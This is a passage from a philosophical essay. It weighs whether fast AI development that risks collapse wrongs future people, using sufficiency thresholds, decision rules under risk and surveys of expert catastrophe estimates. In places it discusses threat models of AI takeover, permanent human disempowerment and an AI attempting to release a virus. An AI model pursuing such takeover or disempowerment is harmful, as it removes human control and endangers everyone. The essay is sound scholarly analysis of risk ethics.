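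How this applies to AI depends on how a collapse would come about. If only luck stood between Fast and a collapse, Fast would be like roulette. If several independent safeguards would all have to fail, a collapse might count as abnormal, and a defender of Fast could say that choosing it infringed nobody's right. If a collapse would be a normal outcome of both policies, both would infringe Smith's right, even though a collapse is ten times as likely under Fast. Smith says that adding revolvers can make roulette less bad without making it acceptable. By the same reasoning, Slow could infringe the right and still be much better than Fast.

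### Danger that ends before a person is born

The discussion so far assumes that Ines is in danger at some point in her life, which may be false. Suppose that Fast is dangerous for twenty years, after which the collapse has either happened or become impossible, and that Ines is born fifty years after the society's choice. A risk is live for a person if it is still unresolved during their life. Ines inherits the result of the society's gamble, but it was never a live risk for her, so she is never exposed to it.

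On Oberdiek's account, a risk has to close off somebody's options, and Ines had no options until the danger was over. It is as if someone had set traps in a field and cleared them away before she was born. Bowen makes the same point about a baby who is endangered but not injured. The baby grows up to have the autonomous life it would have had anyway, so the danger has not interfered with that life. The argument is even stronger for someone like Ines, who did not exist at the time.

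Finkelstein's account could perhaps cover Ines, since people can have preferences about the past. She might wish that her ancestors had not gambled with the world she would live in. But the gamble turned out well, and she would not exist without it, so it is hard to see how that frustrated wish makes her life worse.

On Kumar's theory, the society may still have wronged Ines, because his test does not require her to exist while the danger lasts. But her complaint would be about how the society treated future people when it made its choice. It would not show that she ever lived in unsafe conditions, so it could not show that she fell below a safety threshold.

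The same is true of Mara, who lives at 20 after the collapse. She may well be unsafe, but because of the disease and violence the collapse left behind. The original 10% risk ended before she was born, so it adds nothing to her claim. That risk fell on the people alive during the twenty dangerous years, and many of them, like Tomas, have the ordinary comparative complaint if the collapse comes.

The threshold is more useful when a danger lasts. Meyer and his co-authors describe a proposal to cool the Earth by putting gases into the lower stratosphere to reflect sunlight. People would have to keep doing this for a long time, because stopping could cause abrupt and very damaging warming. Later generations would inherit that danger along with the cooler climate. AI could create a similar danger if Fast left people dependent on systems that might fail disastrously in any year. Ines would then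 live with the danger all her life, even if it never harmed her.

Ines cannot say that the danger took away options she once had, because she was born into it. Raz's requirement avoids this problem, since whether a range of options is adequate does not depend on what it used to be. But his requirement is hard to apply to a danger of general collapse, which, unlike a trap, she cannot avoid by going another way. The danger threatens every option equally, so one could say either that it has spoiled them all or that it has left her with as many as before. Shue's requirement is easier to apply because it depends only on whether Ines has effective protection against a foreseeable threat, not on whether she would have existed without the threat.

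### What she could demand

A safety threshold cannot require zero risk. Meyer and his co-authors make this objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious threats before the science is certain. A principle that forbids every action that might endanger people also forbids many measures that would protect them. The Slow policy has a 1% chance of collapse, and a society that refused both policies would presumably face other dangers. Meyer and his co-authors suggest judging a risk by the nature and probability of the possible harm, who would bear it and what else people could have done.

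Ines could reasonably demand the kind of protection that Shue describes. While the danger lasts, somebody should be watching for signs of failure and have the means to shut the systems down. There should also be enough food and medical supplies in reserve that a failure would not leave people below 50. The society that chose Fast could prepare some of this in advance, but much of the work would fall to Ines's contemporaries, because by then they would control the systems. If she did not have this protection, the natural remedy would be to provide it. Money would make her safer only if she could buy protection with it, and one person can't buy much protection against a general collapse.

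If the danger ended before Ines was born, she needs no protection from it. The society still had a duty to be careful when it chose, but that duty existed because people might end up like Mara, and Ines did not end up like her.

This gives developers an odd incentive to take a risk all at once, which would avoid most complaints about safety without making a collapse any less likely. Suppose they can run either a 10% chance of collapse in a single year or a 0.1% chance every year for 105 years. The total chance is almost the same. In the second case, though, the people born over the next century all live with the danger, and someone born at the start who would otherwise live for eighty years has a 7.7% chance of seeing the collapse. Many more people could therefore complain that they were unsafe. Survivors born after a collapse would be at 20 in either case, and their complaint would be about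 hardship.

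## Judging a chance of falling below the threshold

A society has to choose between Fast and Slow before anyone knows whether the collapse will come. Under either policy, future people will probably have enough but might not. The principle that everyone should have enough therefore does not settle the choice without a rule about probabilities, and different rules give different answers.

### Averaging before or after the comparison

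There are two ways to bring chance into a sufficiency principle, which Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, call ex ante and ex post. The ex ante way is to average a person's level over the possible outcomes and then compare the average with the threshold. The ex post way is to work out the shortfall in each outcome and then average the shortfalls. With the threshold at 50, Fast gives:

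ex ante: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74, so there is no shortfall

ex post: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3

The second figure is the expected shortfall. The collapse doesn't show in the ex ante figure because the good outcome offsets it. As Adler and colleagues point out, on the ex ante approach a fall far below the threshold doesn't matter if it is unlikely enough. If the good outcome is very good, even a likely fall may not matter. For example, if the good outcome under Fast were 800 instead of 80, the average would stay above 50 until the chance of collapse reached about 96%.

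The non-identity problem gives another reason to prefer the ex post approach. If the collapse comes before Mara is born, she never has any chance of living at 80. Nobody will live at 74, which is what the society could expect for future people in general.

### Four rules

A sufficientarian could use any of these rules to judge an uncertain policy:

1. Keep each person's expected level at or above the threshold.
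2. Keep each person's chance of falling below the threshold under a fixed cap.
3. Choose the policy with the lowest expected shortfall.
4. Give any chance of a shortfall absolute priority. This means comparing expected shortfalls first, however small the probabilities, and using levels above the threshold only to break ties.

Rule 1 is ex ante and the others are ex post. The table applies them to Fast and Slow at two thresholds.

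| Rule | Threshold 50 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected level | Fast 74, Slow 69.5: both pass | Fast 74, Slow 69.5: both fail |
| 2. Capped probability | Fast 10%, Slow 1%: only Slow passes a 5% cap | Fast 10%, Slow 100%: both fail a 5% cap |
| 3. Expected shortfall | Fast 3.0, Slow 0.3: Slow is better | Fast 5.5, Slow 5.5: a tie |
| 4. Absolute priority | Slow is better, whatever Fast offers above 50 | A tie on shortfall, which Fast wins |

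With the threshold at 50, rule 1 gives no reason to prefer Slow, since both averages are well above the threshold. Rule 2 gives a reason only if the cap is between 1% and 10%, and a particular cap is as hard to justify here as it was for a right against risk. Rule 2 also ignores how far below the threshold people fall, so it treats a 10% chance of living at 49 the same as a 10% chance of living at 20. The headcount principle has the same fault, and so does the version that Adler and colleagues describe for uncertain outcomes, which ranks policies by the expected number of people who have enough.

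Rule 3 takes account of both probability and depth, but it can treat very different policies as equal. At a threshold of 75:

Fast: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 55 = 5.5

Slow: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 55 = 5.5

Under Slow, everyone is certain to fall below 75, nearly always by 5 points. Under Fast, there is a 90% chance that nobody falls below it and a 10% chance that everyone falls 55 points short. Rule 4 breaks the tie on points above the threshold, where Fast offers a 90% chance of an extra 5 and Slow offers none.

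The tie disappears if a shortfall's weight grows faster than its size. If we square each shortfall before averaging, Fast scores 302.5 and Slow scores 55, so Slow is much better, since lower scores are better. That seems more accurate than a tie, because living at 70 is a mild disappointment compared with living at 20. Adler and colleagues allow for this by letting the user choose how to convert levels of well-being into moral value before adding them up.

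Even without squaring, expected shortfall favours Slow until the threshold reaches 75, whereas counting the people below the threshold favours Fast once it passes 70. Someone who measures how far people fall below the threshold can therefore set it slightly higher and still object to Fast.

### Present poverty against a future collapse

In *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, Rendall (2011) applies a version of rule 3 to climate change. He thinks that if two policies might both impoverish people, we should choose the one with the lower expected deprivation per person. He calculates this by multiplying the share of all present and future people at risk, the probability that they will fall below the threshold, and the likely severity of their deprivation.

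The calculation depends heavily on how long a disaster lasts. Imagine a hundred generations of equal size. Suppose that Slow leaves a fifth of the people in the first three generations at 30, for want of the wealth that Fast would bring, and that any collapse would put all the later generations at 20. With the threshold at 50, the expected deprivation per person is:

Slow: (0.2 × 20 × 3/100) + (0.01 × 30 × 97/100) = 0.41

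Fast: 0.1 × 30 × 97/100 = 2.91

Slow is much better, even though it is certain to leave many people poor. But if the collapse lasted only two generations, the figures would be about 0.13 for Slow and 0.06 for Fast, and Fast would be better. Rendall's argument also depends on how long the poverty lasts. He holds that any significant chance of *permanent* impoverishment outweighs even a high probability that parts of the world will stay poor for a few more generations.

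It would be hard to tell this to the poor of those first three generations. Rendall replies that they need not bear the cost, because a society can pay for caution partly by borrowing. If it avoids the disaster, its descendants should be rich enough to repay the debt. The same reply could work for Slow, which very probably leaves later generations at 70, as long as money could buy what the poor lacked. Borrowing would not help if they needed a medicine that nobody had yet invented.

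### Why absolute priority asks too much

Rule 4 applies strong sufficientarianism to uncertain outcomes. A small reduction in the chance of a shortfall is a benefit below the threshold, so it takes priority over any benefit above the threshold.

Suppose one policy would certainly leave everyone at 80, while another would almost certainly leave them at 8,000 but has a one in a billion chance of leaving them at 20. Rule 4 requires the society to choose the first policy, because its expected shortfall is zero and the second's is 0.00000003. A weak sufficientarian could also prefer the first policy, but only by treating each point below the threshold as worth about 264 billion points above it.

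Timmer reports that the philosopher Carl Knight calls demands like these excessive. Timmer's own two-threshold view avoids some of this excess, since gains to people who are not yet affluent can outweigh a slight risk of deprivation. But if AI had already made people affluent and the choice was whether to make them richer still, the minute chance of deprivation would again decide the matter.

The problem also arises with less extreme numbers. Suppose a third policy, Steady, is certain to leave everyone at exactly 50. Rules 3 and 4 both rank Steady above Slow, which gives people a 99% chance of living at 70. Few people would choose a life at 50 over that prospect, for themselves or for their grandchildren.

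Adler and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose everyone faces the same risk, and one policy gives everyone a higher expected level than another. No ranking that gives shortfalls absolute priority can always prefer the first policy, even though it seems obviously better. Their proof compares a certainty of being exactly at the threshold with a gamble that has a higher average and some chance of falling below, which is the choice between Steady and Fast.

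Strictly, this objection depends on the same people existing under both policies, as Adler and colleagues assume. A defender of rule 4 could reply that only people alive when the choice is made can complain that Steady is worse for them. This defence is weak because Steady still looks like a bad choice for whoever will live under it.

There is also a mathematical problem. Governments often compare policies by giving each outcome a single number for how good it is and averaging these numbers by probability. Adler and colleagues show that no such numbers can give absolute priority to shortfalls and also count every change in which someone gains and nobody loses as an improvement. Suppose a person is just below the threshold, at 49.5. Improvements for people above the threshold must raise the number, but always by less than even a tiny gain for her would, such as a move to 49.51. Each possible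 level for her below the threshold therefore needs its own stretch of the number line, overlapping no other. Every stretch contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels, but there are more levels than fractions.

A sufficientarian who wants to compare policies by a single number can drop absolute priority or stop counting gains above the threshold. Adler and colleagues call the second option upper-limit sufficientarianism, and rule 3 is its simplest version. Otherwise she has to compare policies in two steps, as in rule 4, and accept that a tiny change in the facts may produce a large change in policy.

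### A cautious weak form

In *Risk-Averse Sufficientarianism*, Meyer and Stelzer (2018) defend a risk-averse interpretation of weak sufficientarianism, which avoids rule 4. On this view, a chance of falling below the threshold gets extra weight without overriding everything else. They start from the premise that what people now living do to the climate imposes on future people a risk that their rights will be violated, though it does not necessarily harm them. Meyer had earlier preferred the strong form in his work with Roser.

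The companion piece, Stelzer (2018), in *Climate Change Induced Risk Imposition*, explains part of why a weak form is attractive under risk. Stelzer discusses the proposal to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The dangers probably extend below the sufficiency threshold, but Stelzer thinks even risk-averse sufficientarians cannot rule the proposal out, partly because some risks are unavoidable and imposing them can be permissible, and partly because it matters how the risks and benefits would be distributed. Stelzer concludes that sufficientarians need a more complex theory that lets them weigh risks and trade losses against benefits.

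The same reasoning applies to AI, since even Slow carries some danger. A weak form can also rank all three invented policies sensibly. If each point below 50 counts *w* times as much as a point above it, Slow is better than Fast when *w* is more than about 2.7 and better than Steady when *w* is less than 66. Any weight between those figures makes Slow the best of the three. No version of rule 4 can rank Slow first while Steady is available. Meyer and Stelzer's reading does not specify the weight, but the range is wide enough that a defender of Slow does not need a precise figure.

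Risk aversion could also enter through the probabilities. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that we should give more weight to a policy's worse possible consequences while still giving some weight to the better ones. Part of her argument concerns how to choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, which is always our position with future people. One simple way to follow her advice is to start from the bad outcome and add the possible gain, multiplied by the square of its probability:

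Fast: 20 + 0.9² × 60 = 68.6

Slow: 20 + 0.99² × 50 = 69.0

Slow now ranks slightly above Fast even without a threshold, so someone who rejects sufficientarianism can still prefer Slow out of caution. But compensation requires the threshold, because we cannot tell from caution about averages what Mara lacks that others should have provided.

### Falling together or separately

None of the four rules distinguishes a disaster that hits everyone from one that hits a few. Under a policy called Lottery, exactly one person in ten will live at 20 and the rest at 80, with everyone equally likely to be unlucky. Each person has an expected level of 74, a 10% chance of falling below 50, and an expected shortfall of 3. These figures are the same under Fast, even though Fast leaves either everybody or nobody at 20.

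Adler and colleagues defend this indifference with a smaller example. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting 2 or 0. In one version they win or lose together, and in the other Bob wins exactly when Ann loses. Each person's prospects are the same in both versions, so Adler and colleagues consider the versions equally good. The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks it is better for people to win or lose together, because the result is then always equal. On his view, Fast would be better than Lottery.

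The possibility of compensation, however, is a reason to prefer Lottery. Nine people at 80 could raise the tenth from 20 to 50 by giving up about 3.3 points each, if well-being could pass between them without loss. After a general collapse, everyone nearby is at 20 and has nothing to spare. The expected shortfall therefore understates how bad a shared disaster is in practice, unless someone has set help aside beforehand.

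### When the number of people also varies

Adler and colleagues hold the size of the population fixed and leave changes in it to future work, but a collapse would surely change it. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, let the population size vary but don't include risk. They use a critical level, the level of wellbeing at which adding an extra person, without affecting anyone else, makes things neither better nor worse.

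The critical level need not be the same as the threshold. The companion article, *Critical-level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021), measures people's gains and losses from a single level that serves as both. Bossert and colleagues separate the two and prove that the critical level cannot be lower than the threshold, given absolute priority and the principle that a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses.

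An example shows why. Let the threshold be 50 and suppose that the critical level is 40. Compare these groups:

- A has one person at 41 and one at 60.
- B has one person at 40 and two at 60.
- C has two people at 60.

A is better than B, because absolute priority puts people below 50 first, and 41 is better than 40. B is exactly as good as C, because adding someone at the critical level makes no difference. So A is better than C. But C is the same as A except that one person has moved from 41 to 60, so C must be better.

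Bossert and colleagues use the gap between the critical level and the threshold to address two well-known puzzles. The repugnant conclusion, named by Parfit, is that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The sadistic conclusion, named by Gustaf Arrhenius, is that adding a few people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding more people whose lives are. The repugnant conclusion does not arise if the critical level is above 0, the level of a life barely worth living, and the sadistic conclusion does not arise if the threshold is 0. Critical-level sufficientarianism uses a single level for the two roles, so it cannot avoid both conclusions.

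But separating the levels does not help Mara. She has enough if the threshold is 0, and if it is 50, the sadistic conclusion returns. In the simplest version of the ranking, adding one person at −1 creates a shortfall of 51 and adding two people like Mara creates one of 60, so adding the person at −1 counts as better. Anyone who uses this family of rankings to say that Mara falls short has to accept results like that.

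Absolute priority also becomes stranger when population size can change. A world containing a single person at 50 ranks above a world with billions of people at 80 and one at 49. Any large population will almost certainly include somebody below the threshold, so the ranking gives a strong reason to prefer a small one. Rendall's measure avoids this by using deprivation per person, but adding well-off people lowers that average without helping anyone who is deprived.

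Mara's claim to compensation does not depend on solving these puzzles. She exists and is 30 points short, and a fund could help her without anyone first deciding how many people there should have been. The puzzles affect the earlier question of whether the society should have chosen Slow.

### When nobody knows the odds

The discussion so far has used probabilities of 10% and 1% as though everyone accepted them. Under deep uncertainty, people either have no sound basis for a probability or have several conflicting estimates, as they do for AI.

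People who disagree only about the size of the danger can still use Rule 3 to agree on a policy. A collapse leaves people at 20 under both policies, so with the threshold at 50 the expected shortfall is 30 times the chance of collapse. Someone who puts that chance at 40% under Fast and 4% under Slow can agree with someone who puts it at 0.1% and 0.01%, because both think Slow is safer. They would disagree if one of them thought Slow was more dangerous, for example because a less careful country would take the lead.

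The weak form depends more on the numbers, because it weighs the danger against the benefits of speed. If the chances were 0.1% and 0.01%, Slow would be better only if *w* were more than about 370, rather than 2.7. Two people who agree completely about morality could therefore disagree about Fast because they trust different forecasters.

A natural response is to average the estimates. If we think the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, we can treat it as 10%. On rule 3, the expected shortfall is then the same as if we knew the chance was 10%. Rendall argues that uncertainty about the climate is a reason for more caution. He points out that an unclear threat is not necessarily a small one, and that people are especially likely to misjudge the odds of unlikely events. He also criticises the economist William Nordhaus for omitting truly catastrophic outcomes from his model while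 admitting that he could not rule them out.

Rendall's argument is strongest for dangers that experts consider very unlikely. Suppose that analysts put the chance of a collapse at one in a thousand, but there is a 5% chance that their analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 20%. The overall chance is then:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = about 1.1%

This is eleven times the original estimate. An estimate close to zero can be far too low but only slightly too high. An estimate of 50% could as easily be too high as too low, so uncertainty alone would not be a reason for more caution.

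Ignoring probabilities altogether works badly. A society could choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, but that rule can't decide between Fast and Slow, because the worst outcome is 20 under both. Rule 4 is not much better, because it requires a society to act on the slightest difference between two expected shortfalls. When the odds are unknown, that difference may depend on guesses about one-in-a-billion events, and a slightly different guess would reverse the decision.

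Disputed odds also make it harder to judge afterwards whether the choice of Fast was a breach. Mara is 30 points below the threshold whatever anyone believed, but a developer could say that nobody had shown the danger to be serious. If that were a complete defence, developers would have a reason not to study the danger. The Maastricht Principles deal with this by putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, so a developer who had avoided looking for evidence could not rely on the lack of it.

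## Whether catastrophic AI risk breaches the threshold

Fast's 10% chance of collapse is invented, but premise 4 is about real developers. Anyone defending that premise has to say roughly how likely a catastrophe is, what kind it would be, and whether it would leave anyone born later below the threshold.

### What the estimates are worth

In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts published its fourth survey of AI researchers, conducted in December 2024. The group asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

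Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes of this kind to count, so the researchers were giving their judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". But International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

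Estimates of the risk vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models probably learned the figure from what people had written, including earlier surveys. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts in which three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to give an estimate.

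Results also depend on who answers. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard debate, and their median answer was around 50%. Wording also affects the answers. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing among the known weaknesses of such surveys.

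Some critics reject this way of estimating the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an earlier round of the survey, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a scientific finding, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. In the same article, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, gives a more direct reason to doubt the danger. An AI system trying to release a deadly virus would have to get many delicate physical steps right, and he thinks it would more likely fail.

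More than a hundred experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an official review led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

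People at the AI companies draw the same distinction between present and future systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but he called the risk from today's models low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk at about 10–25% in interviews. Other estimates are conditional, which makes them hard to compare. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), one OpenAI employee reportedly puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

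The most useful figures for comparing Fast and Slow come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. It asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. These are the median answers:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
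| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the invented 10% and 1%, but the experts were comparing two speeds of technical progress, not two policies. A society could have good or bad safeguards at either speed.

How precise the estimate must be depends on how we read premise 4. On the narrow reading, only an actual disaster is a breach, so the probability matters mainly for whether a developer could have foreseen the disaster. Half of the surveyed researchers put the probability at 10% or more, so a developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. On the wide reading, the risk itself is the breach, and a range of 0% to 70% is too broad to show whether developers have exceeded any particular limit.

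IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, a level that is intolerable under many risk frameworks. But the experts counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and the world could lose that much money without leaving anyone's grandchildren below the threshold of 50.

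### Five ways Fast could turn out

Whether a future person falls below the threshold depends on which outcome Fast leads to.

| Outcome of Fast | Future people who fall below | Relevant threshold | Where the wrong lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction before anyone new is born | Nobody | None | No future person is wronged |
| Extinction after new people are born | Those it kills young | A decent life, including a normal lifespan | The result |
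| Collapse with survivors | Survivors like Mara | Needs for a decent life | The result |
| Comfort without self-government | Everyone born into it | Central capabilities | The result |
| Lifelong danger but no disaster | Everyone left without protection | Safety as a separate requirement | The exposure |

If AI caused **extinction before anyone new was born**, no future person would have a complaint, because there would be no future people. This is the hardest case for the threshold argument, and the next part of this section addresses it.

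**Extinction after new people are born** is different. Growiec and Prettner point out that extinction might come some time after AI takes control, through bad luck or because the AI gained a new capability. Suppose it comes thirty years after the choice of Fast and kills Lena, who is twelve and has always lived at 80. She was never below 50, so she has no complaint under a threshold that applies to each moment.

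We could instead apply the threshold to whole lives. If having enough means living eighty years at a level of 50, the threshold is 4,000 points. Lena had 12 × 80 = 960, which is far too little. But someone killed at 55 after living at a level of 80 would have had 4,400, so this measure implies that she still had enough, which is hard to accept. It seems better to count a normal lifespan as something people need for a decent life, however good their years are. Lena then falls below the threshold because she dies at twelve, and the wrong lies in her death rather than in the earlier risk.

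**A collapse with survivors** is Mara's case, and it fits the argument best. She is 30 points below the threshold and lacks what she needs for a decent life. It is hard to know how likely this outcome is. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the chance of a certain number of deaths, not how people would live generations later. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, yet English labourers' wages rose afterwards because there were fewer of them.

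To get from the forecast to Mara, we have to multiply by the chance that such a catastrophe causes lasting hardship. If that chance were 30%, the figures for 2100 would give:

rapid progress: 0.10 × 0.3 = 3%

slow progress: 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%

The 30% is a guess, and nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate it. If the percentage is the same at both speeds, rapid progress is still five times as dangerous for people like Mara. But the absolute chance that anyone will have her claim is well below the headline figure.

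**Comfort without self-government** is the outcome in which people permanently lose control of how society runs but still live well. Growiec and Prettner count survival in a permanently inferior state as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and the AI Impacts question also covers permanent disempowerment. People could lose control without a sudden takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, who worry that many parts of society could each gradually move away from human influence.

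People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still worry about this outcome. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, though Growiec and Prettner list him as giving extinction a 0% chance. In a survey of 103 researchers reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, as the main risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress was rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

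If a small group controls the AI systems of a rich society, other people there fall below a threshold that includes taking part in political decisions, but not one defined as a level of well-being. It is less certain that they fall below a threshold based on the needs for a decent life. Those needs include some autonomy, but people could choose their own work, friends and religion without having any say in government.

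If the threshold includes political participation, people living under authoritarian governments today are also below it. Slow would leave many of them there, so a defender would have to show that Fast makes such government more common or harder to escape. The AI case may be worse because the regime would be permanent. One person may feel no difference between living under a permanent regime and living under one that will fall a century after her death, but people under an ordinary dictatorship can at least try to change it together, and some succeed. If AI made that impossible, people would lose a power that even a dictator's subjects have. They would have a real complaint, but it is harder to defend than Mara's because it depends on a more disputed threshold.

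In the case of **lifelong danger without disaster**, Ines has a well-being level of 80 but lives her whole life with AI systems that might fail at any time. She falls below the threshold only if people are owed safety as well as well-being and nobody has given her effective protection. If both are true, she is wronged by being exposed to the danger.

How much danger she faces depends on when she is born, because a risk has to be live during her lifetime to expose her to it. On the forecasts for rapid progress, half of the 10% risk by 2100 has already passed by 2050. If no catastrophe has happened by then, a person born that year faces about this chance of one by 2100:

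(0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 5.3%

This is rough, since it combines the median answers to two different questions. If most of the danger lay in the next ten years, most future people would be born after it had passed. A higher estimate of the risk can therefore mean fewer complaints about exposure, if the danger is also expected soon.

### When a worse disaster leaves fewer complaints

Suppose Fast's bad outcome is extinction before anyone new is born, while Slow still has a 1% chance of a collapse with survivors. Fast's expected shortfall for future people then drops from 3 to 0, and Slow's stays at 0.3.

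If we choose the policy with the lowest expected shortfall and count only future people, Fast now beats Slow *because* its disaster is worse. This is true even if not all of Fast's disasters are extinctions. If a share *q* were extinctions and the rest were collapses, Fast's expected shortfall would be 3(1 − *q*), which is lower than Slow's when *q* is above 90%.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the second would also prevent everything that humanity might have gone on to do. The threshold view points the other way, because only the first war leaves survivors whose descendants may have a complaint.

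It is difficult to argue that extinction wrongs the people who would otherwise have lived. On the view Meyer describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only people who exist at some time count. The threshold argument already relies on this view to explain why a couple who decide against having children wrong nobody, so its defenders cannot drop the view when they turn to extinction.

English law once had a similar gap. Until 1846, the relatives of a person killed by negligence generally had no claim, so a railway company could owe more for injuring a passenger than for killing him. Parliament fixed this by giving a claim to the dead person's dependants, but that solution would not work after extinction because there would be no dependants left.

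The case is partly artificial. About 130 million babies are born each year, so an extinction ten years after the choice would kill more than a billion children born in the meantime, who would have the same complaint as Lena. The difficulty remains, though, because it is hard to believe that the wrong of ending humanity depends on how many children are born before it happens.

#### The claims of people already alive

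Extinction would kill the more than eight billion people alive today. Since they exist under either policy, they can complain that Fast made them worse off than Slow would have. Tomas, who was alive when the society chose Fast, has this ordinary complaint, which doesn't depend on a threshold. This is the most straightforward reply, and it is enough to show that extinction would wrong billions of people.

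It is less clear that Fast is a bad bet for them beforehand, because they might also gain from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow. Suppose a baby alive at the choice could expect lives of those lengths, and that the bad outcome under either policy would kill her at once:

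Fast: 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 years

Slow: 0.99 × 85 = 84.2 years

On average she gets slightly more years under Fast. An elderly person with a disease that Fast might cure could have a much stronger reason to prefer it. So the objection on behalf of living people has to rely on something besides averages, such as caution or the fact that nobody asked them. Growiec and Prettner give some support to caution. They model a planner who acts for a representative person and can choose whether to develop AI that does all valuable work better than people. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would often choose not to develop it if some risk of extinction remained. This result can reverse if extra wealth can increase well-being without limit.

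Even a strong complaint from living people leaves out the loss Parfit cared about, because they would lose just as many years of life if a small group survived and rebuilt civilisation as if humanity ended. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value, such as scientific research or passing on a tradition, depends on others living after them. If so, extinction would take something extra from the living, but most of the loss Parfit had in mind would still not be a loss to anyone.

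#### Duties that correspond to no one's right

The remaining reply is that people have a duty not to end humanity, even though no future person has a right that they refrain. This duty would be impersonal, like the principle Parfit used to condemn depletion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that ethics between generations needs impersonal considerations. A defender of the threshold can combine these with rights and say that Fast is impersonally wrong if it risks extinction, and that it wrongs Mara if it leads to a collapse.

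If the loss of future lives is impersonally bad, adding good lives seems impersonally good, and a duty to promote the good might require people to have more children than they want. A defender of this view can limit the duty to preserving humanity rather than enlarging it, but has to explain why the duty stops there.

I think the combined view is right, because rejecting it seems to require accepting that extinction is less serious than collapse, which few people would accept. The view implies that the compensation due after a disaster cannot measure how bad the disaster was. A developer that assessed its plans only by what it might have to pay future claimants would have no reason to prefer a collapse with survivors to extinction.

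### The cost of going slowly

Developers can use the threshold to argue against Slow by pointing to the people AI might have saved. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

Most malaria victims are small children, so many of the people who would die in 2050 have not been born. A child who dies of malaria at three falls below any plausible threshold for a decent life. If she is born long after the society chose Slow, she would not have existed under Fast, so she is in the same position as Mara. Meyer's account of harm covers allowing harm as well as causing it, so anyone who thinks Fast can wrong Mara has to take seriously the idea that Slow can wrong this child.

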